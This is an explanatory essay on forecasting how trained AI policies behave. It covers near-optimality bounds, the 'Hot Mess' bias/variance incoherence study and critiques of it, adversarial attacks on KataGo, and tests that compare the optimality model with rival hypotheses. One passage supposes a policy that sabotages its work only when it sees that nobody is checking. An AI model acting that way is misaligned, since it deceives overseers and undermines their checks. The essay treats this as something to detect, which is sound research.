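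Their conclusion still holds after this correction in most cases that matter. Stopping early can't produce anything better than the best function the network can represent, so a model always misses its objective if its approximation error is above zero. A language model's approximation error is almost certainly above zero, but the error can be zero for a simple game like noughts and crosses, where a modest network could pick a best move in every position and slightly different parameters would give the same moves.

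Maier and colleagues argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose systems, because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. A shortfall alone doesn't establish this conclusion. We would also need to know how large it is and which situations it affects.

### When a near miss still predicts well

Suppose that a policy's average reward is within ε of the maximum, and that every alternative to the best action is worse by at least Δ. Each departure from the best action then loses at least Δ, so the policy can depart from it at most a fraction

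ε / Δ

of the time. If ε is 0.01 and Δ is 0.5, the policy takes the best action at least 98% of the time. If Δ is only 0.02, it could take another action half the time. A near miss therefore predicts well when the best action is far ahead of the others.

For a choice along a scale, such as how to divide effort, the loss near the peak grows roughly with the square of the distance from it, so halving the range of behaviour requires cutting the permitted loss to about a quarter. In the example with ten units of effort, a permitted loss of 1% allowed between 6.76 and 9 units on the first task. Reducing it to 0.25% narrows the range to between about 7.4 and 8.5 units.

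These limits apply to averages over all the situations in which the policy acts, so they are weak for rare ones. If a decision arises once in every 1,000 episodes and the wrong choice reduces reward by 0.5, a policy that always chooses wrongly loses an average of only 0.0005 per episode. Its average reward could be very close to the optimum even if it is always wrong in the situation a developer most wants to forecast.

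Maier and colleagues accept that trained models usually stay close to the best function on inputs that resemble their training data. They regard estimation error as the most serious of the three errors because it changes the algorithm's target. In one of their examples, a vision model learns to associate insects with leaves and then fails to recognise insects on unusual backgrounds. More computation wouldn't help if every insect in its training pictures sat on a leaf. Coming close to the best function in training is therefore poor evidence of how the model will handle an insect on a plate, even though it is good evidence of how it will handle more pictures of leaves.

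### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A policy may also behave differently each time it faces the same task. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent, based on a survey in which separate groups of people ranked the intelligence and the coherence of animals, people, organisations and AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They ran the same model on the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error:

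error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error.

On a single test that a system passes with probability p, the squared error is 1 − p, made up of a bias part, (1 − p)², and a variance part, p(1 − p). A system that always fails has an error of 1, all bias, while one that passes half the time has an error of 0.5, half of which is variance. The error-incoherence on a single test is p. Over many tests, it is the chance that the system would pass a test in another run if it failed that test in one run.

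Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the models' own attitudes to safety. For the software repairs, they measured squared error over all unit tests. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a measure based on KL divergence, and other measures gave similar results.

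Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder tasks usually need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same task. Runs longer than the median for their task were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially less consistent. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

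Averaging several answers had a clearer effect, dividing the variance by the number of answers and leaving the bias unchanged. If a system's bias² and variance are both 0.25, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.0625 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. This remedy works less well for actions than for answers, because an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with three others.

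The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that steps towards a function's minimum. As the transformers grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they improved more at aiming for the minimum than at reliably reaching it.

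### What the split can and cannot tell us

RobertM argues in the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, though it would hardly ever go wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as coherent. He also objects that the small transformers had a high bias because they lacked ability, which is not evidence of whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

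In their replies, Hägele and colleagues accepted that their wording had caused confusion and that some of it overstated the implications. They defended the finding about task length and argued that developers try to reduce total error, however it divides into bias and variance. In their revised summary, they call the link with model size inconsistent and the result about long tasks their most robust.

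RobertM is right that the split doesn't tell us how dangerous a system is. A system that always fails a hard test has an error-incoherence of 0%. If a better system passes the test 20% of the time, its error-incoherence rises to 20% even though its error falls to 0.8. A forecaster therefore needs the total error as well as the split.

Bias can come from random slips as well as from a wrong goal. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal slip at each step. It completes 10-step tasks 90% of the time, 100-step tasks 37% of the time, and 500-step tasks less than 1% of the time. If we record only success and failure, its error on the 500-step tasks is almost entirely bias, even though it fails at random points.

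A policy's errors can also serve a purpose when they vary from run to run. According to one of the replies, a deceptive schemer would produce errors dominated by bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that we don't want. But a policy might sabotage its work only when it sees a sign that nobody is checking. If the sign appears in 5% of runs, the policy passes the other 95%, so its error-incoherence is 95%. If we sort the runs by whether the sign appeared, there is no variance within either group. We should therefore look for a hidden condition before we call a failure random.

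Variance in a policy's behaviour is evidence against maximisation only when it exceeds what the optimality model predicts. With a penalty for departing from the starting model, the best policy in the earlier flattery example flattered 45% of the time at β = 0.5. Repeated runs of that policy would produce both flattery and honesty, as the optimality model predicts.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about length. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. The pattern would then reflect the questions and not the models. This is a reasonable objection for multiple-choice questions. It matters most to anyone extending the trend to future models, since a forecaster who only needs to know whether long runs will disagree can use the correlation between length and disagreement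 without explaining it.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) seems to show the opposite effect of model size. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its wrong answers were often identical, especially in larger models and models built for reasoning. Both results can be true. If a model is right half the time and gives the same wrong answer the other half, we can predict what its mistake will be but not when it will make it, so half of its squared error is variance.

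Researchers disagree about how errors build up over a long task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to judge agents' runs and found that 69.5% of runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task. In software engineering, agents often overlooked a mistake but recovered anyway, while agents operating a computer tended to notice mistakes but stay stuck. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes failure to gradual drift from the sequence of tools that successful runs use, rather than to single early mistakes. Its analysis assumes that differences between runs of the same task are random.

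*How Language Models Fail* (2026) found both early and late failures. In 14 of 23 model-dataset pairs, signs of uncertainty early in the reasoning predicted failure better than the whole chain did. In the other nine, prediction kept improving until the end of the chain. Many of the early cases were statistically weak, but the mixture makes it unlikely that one account of how errors build up will fit every system.

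### Rules that work only where they were learned

In work from 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to attack KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The attackers won by steering KataGo into unusual positions where it misjudged whether a large group of its stones was safe, even though they didn't play Go well in general. Human experts could learn to beat KataGo the same way.

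KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and such positions presumably came up too rarely to matter. A forecaster who assumed near-optimal play would have been right about almost every game between strong players but badly wrong about games that reached these positions. Developers then trained Go programs against the attacks. In 2024, researchers tested three kinds of defence and found that some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all three. Resisting known attacks was therefore poor evidence that a program's underlying rule had become sound.

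We may predict such a policy better by modelling the rule it uses instead of the optimum. *Suboptimal foraging theory* (Railsback, 2022) makes a similar argument in biology, that approximate decision rules can model animals better than exact optimisation, particularly when many animals affect one another.

His simplest example has five patches, and a forager has to choose where to spend each of ten days:

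| Patch | Daily chance of finding food | Daily chance of surviving predators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An exact solution works backwards from the tenth day to find the best patch for every day and level of energy reserves. Under the approximate rule, the forager chooses the best patch each day, assuming that conditions will never change and that it will stay there until the end. Those assumptions are clearly wrong. On the first day, the forager judges Patch 3 as if it offered only a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) of surviving predators, although it will probably move somewhere safer once it has eaten. But because it reconsiders every day, its choices and survival are very close to optimal.

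The approximate rule is more useful once foragers interact. Suppose that each forager in a patch makes the others safer, so that with n foragers the chance of survival is

1 − 20(1 − S) / (20 + n),

where S is the value in the table. With 40 foragers in Patch 3, survival there rises from 0.85 to 0.95. That is as safe as an empty Patch 2, and there is more food. The best patch now depends on where everyone else goes, which depends on their luck so far. Railsback says that no clear optimum exists for the individual, but the rule still gives a prediction, and the simulated foragers gather in Patch 3.

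Railsback's models of trout and salmon use the same kind of rule. They have reproduced several patterns seen in real fish, including how fish change habitat in response to competition, temperature and predators. This is good evidence that approximate rules can predict well. It doesn't show that they predict better than an exact optimum when both are available, because he doesn't report comparing the two on the same animals. His case for approximate rules is strongest where nobody can compute the optimum.

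He is wary of using machine learning to produce such rules, because learned behaviour solves only the problem it was trained on and may fail under other conditions. A trained AI policy is itself learned behaviour, so the warning applies to it. A rule like "assume that things will stay as they are" is worth testing as an alternative to the optimality model, especially when several AI agents share an environment.

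### Comparing the optimality model with its rivals

A correct forecast is weak evidence for maximisation if simpler forecasts are also correct. A forecaster should write down at least three rival hypotheses: that the policy behaves like its starting model, that it imitates its training examples, and that it follows a simple rule.

Suppose a coding agent may run tests before submitting a program. A correct program earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Without tests, the program is wrong 40% of the time, and each test halves the chance that an error remains. Each test carries a penalty of c, which the prompt states. The average reward for n tests is

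1 − 0.4 · 0.5ⁿ − c · n.

The third test adds 0.05 before the penalty and the fourth adds 0.025, so at a penalty of 0.03 the agent should run three. Suppose also that the starting model ran six tests and that people ran four in the training examples. The forecasts are:

| Forecast | Penalty of 0.015 | Penalty of 0.03 | Penalty of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality model | 4 tests | 3 tests | 2 tests |
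| No change from the starting model | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Imitation of training examples | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Simple rule: always run three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If training used a penalty of 0.03 and the agent runs three tests, we can reject the starting model and imitation, but not the simple rule. We have to change the penalty to distinguish that rule from the optimality model. It helps to change nothing else, since a new programming language or a longer prompt could also affect the number of tests. As a control, we can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the instructions. If this changes the number of tests as much as the penalty does, the agent's response to the penalty is only weak evidence for the optimality model.

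Repeated runs show how much an agent's behaviour varies around its average. Suppose an agent runs 2.5 tests on average at a penalty of 0.08. If it switches between two and three tests, its average reward is 0.725, close to the maximum of 0.74, but if it switches between none and five, the average is only 0.59. *Capable but Unreliable* uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those a model always completes, those it always fails and those with mixed results. It treats mixed results as a sign of unreliability rather than inability.

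Small samples can make these groups hard to tell apart. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing all 30 runs. If the success rate is near 50%, 30 runs leave an uncertainty of about 18 percentage points either way, and reducing that to 5 points takes nearly 400 runs.

The last step is to test the model on conditions that weren't used to build it. Suppose the agent runs one more test than predicted at each of the three penalties. The forecaster could explain this by assuming that the agent treats a wrong program as twice as bad as its reward implies, but a habit of running one extra test would also explain it. Now suppose that better tests catch 90% of errors instead of half. At a penalty of 0.03, two tests are optimal whether or not the agent treats errors as twice as bad, but an agent with the habit will run three.

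*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests further tests for inconsistent failures on long tasks. If an agent succeeds when it sees the relevant instruction again just before the decision, it had probably lost track of the instruction. If it succeeds when offered an explicit chance to ask for more information, it had probably failed to look. If it still fails after both changes, the failure may come from its values. Nobody has yet run these tests on the *Hot Mess* data. A reminder could also make an agent with bad motives suspect that someone is watching, so success after a reminder doesn't prove that its motives were good.

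| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The surprising behaviour scores higher than the predicted one | The modeller misdescribed the objective, a constraint or the actions | Correct the description and predict when the behaviour will stop paying |
| The surprising behaviour scores lower, and the policy rarely tried anything better | Training never found or reinforced the better behaviour | Add examples of it, resume training and see whether it lasts |
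| Behaviour matches the starting model or the training examples | Reward had little effect on this behaviour | Retrain with a different reward |
| Behaviour is right in training conditions but doesn't change with the payoffs | A fixed rule, or a change that the policy can't observe | State the change plainly, then try retraining under it |
| Behaviour moves in the right direction but by the wrong amount | A missing term in the objective, or a compromise between training conditions | Measure the term separately, or train under one condition only |
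| Identical tasks give different results | Lost context, accumulated slips, a hidden cue, or an optimum that is itself random | Repeat the runs, sort them by possible cues and compare the spread with the forecast |
| Every run fails in the same way | A wrong objective, a mistaken belief or a lack of ability | Ask for the right behaviour directly and ask what the agent expects to happen |
| Familiar cases go well but odd ones go badly | A rule that works only near the training data | Train an attacker to find failures, then a new attacker after each repair |

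The forecaster should decide before testing what result would count against maximisation. For the coding agent, such a result could be still running three tests at a penalty of 0.08 after the prompt has stated the penalty clearly and further training at that penalty has included plenty of attempts with two tests. If that happens, the forecaster should predict three tests and stop looking for an objective that makes three the best choice.
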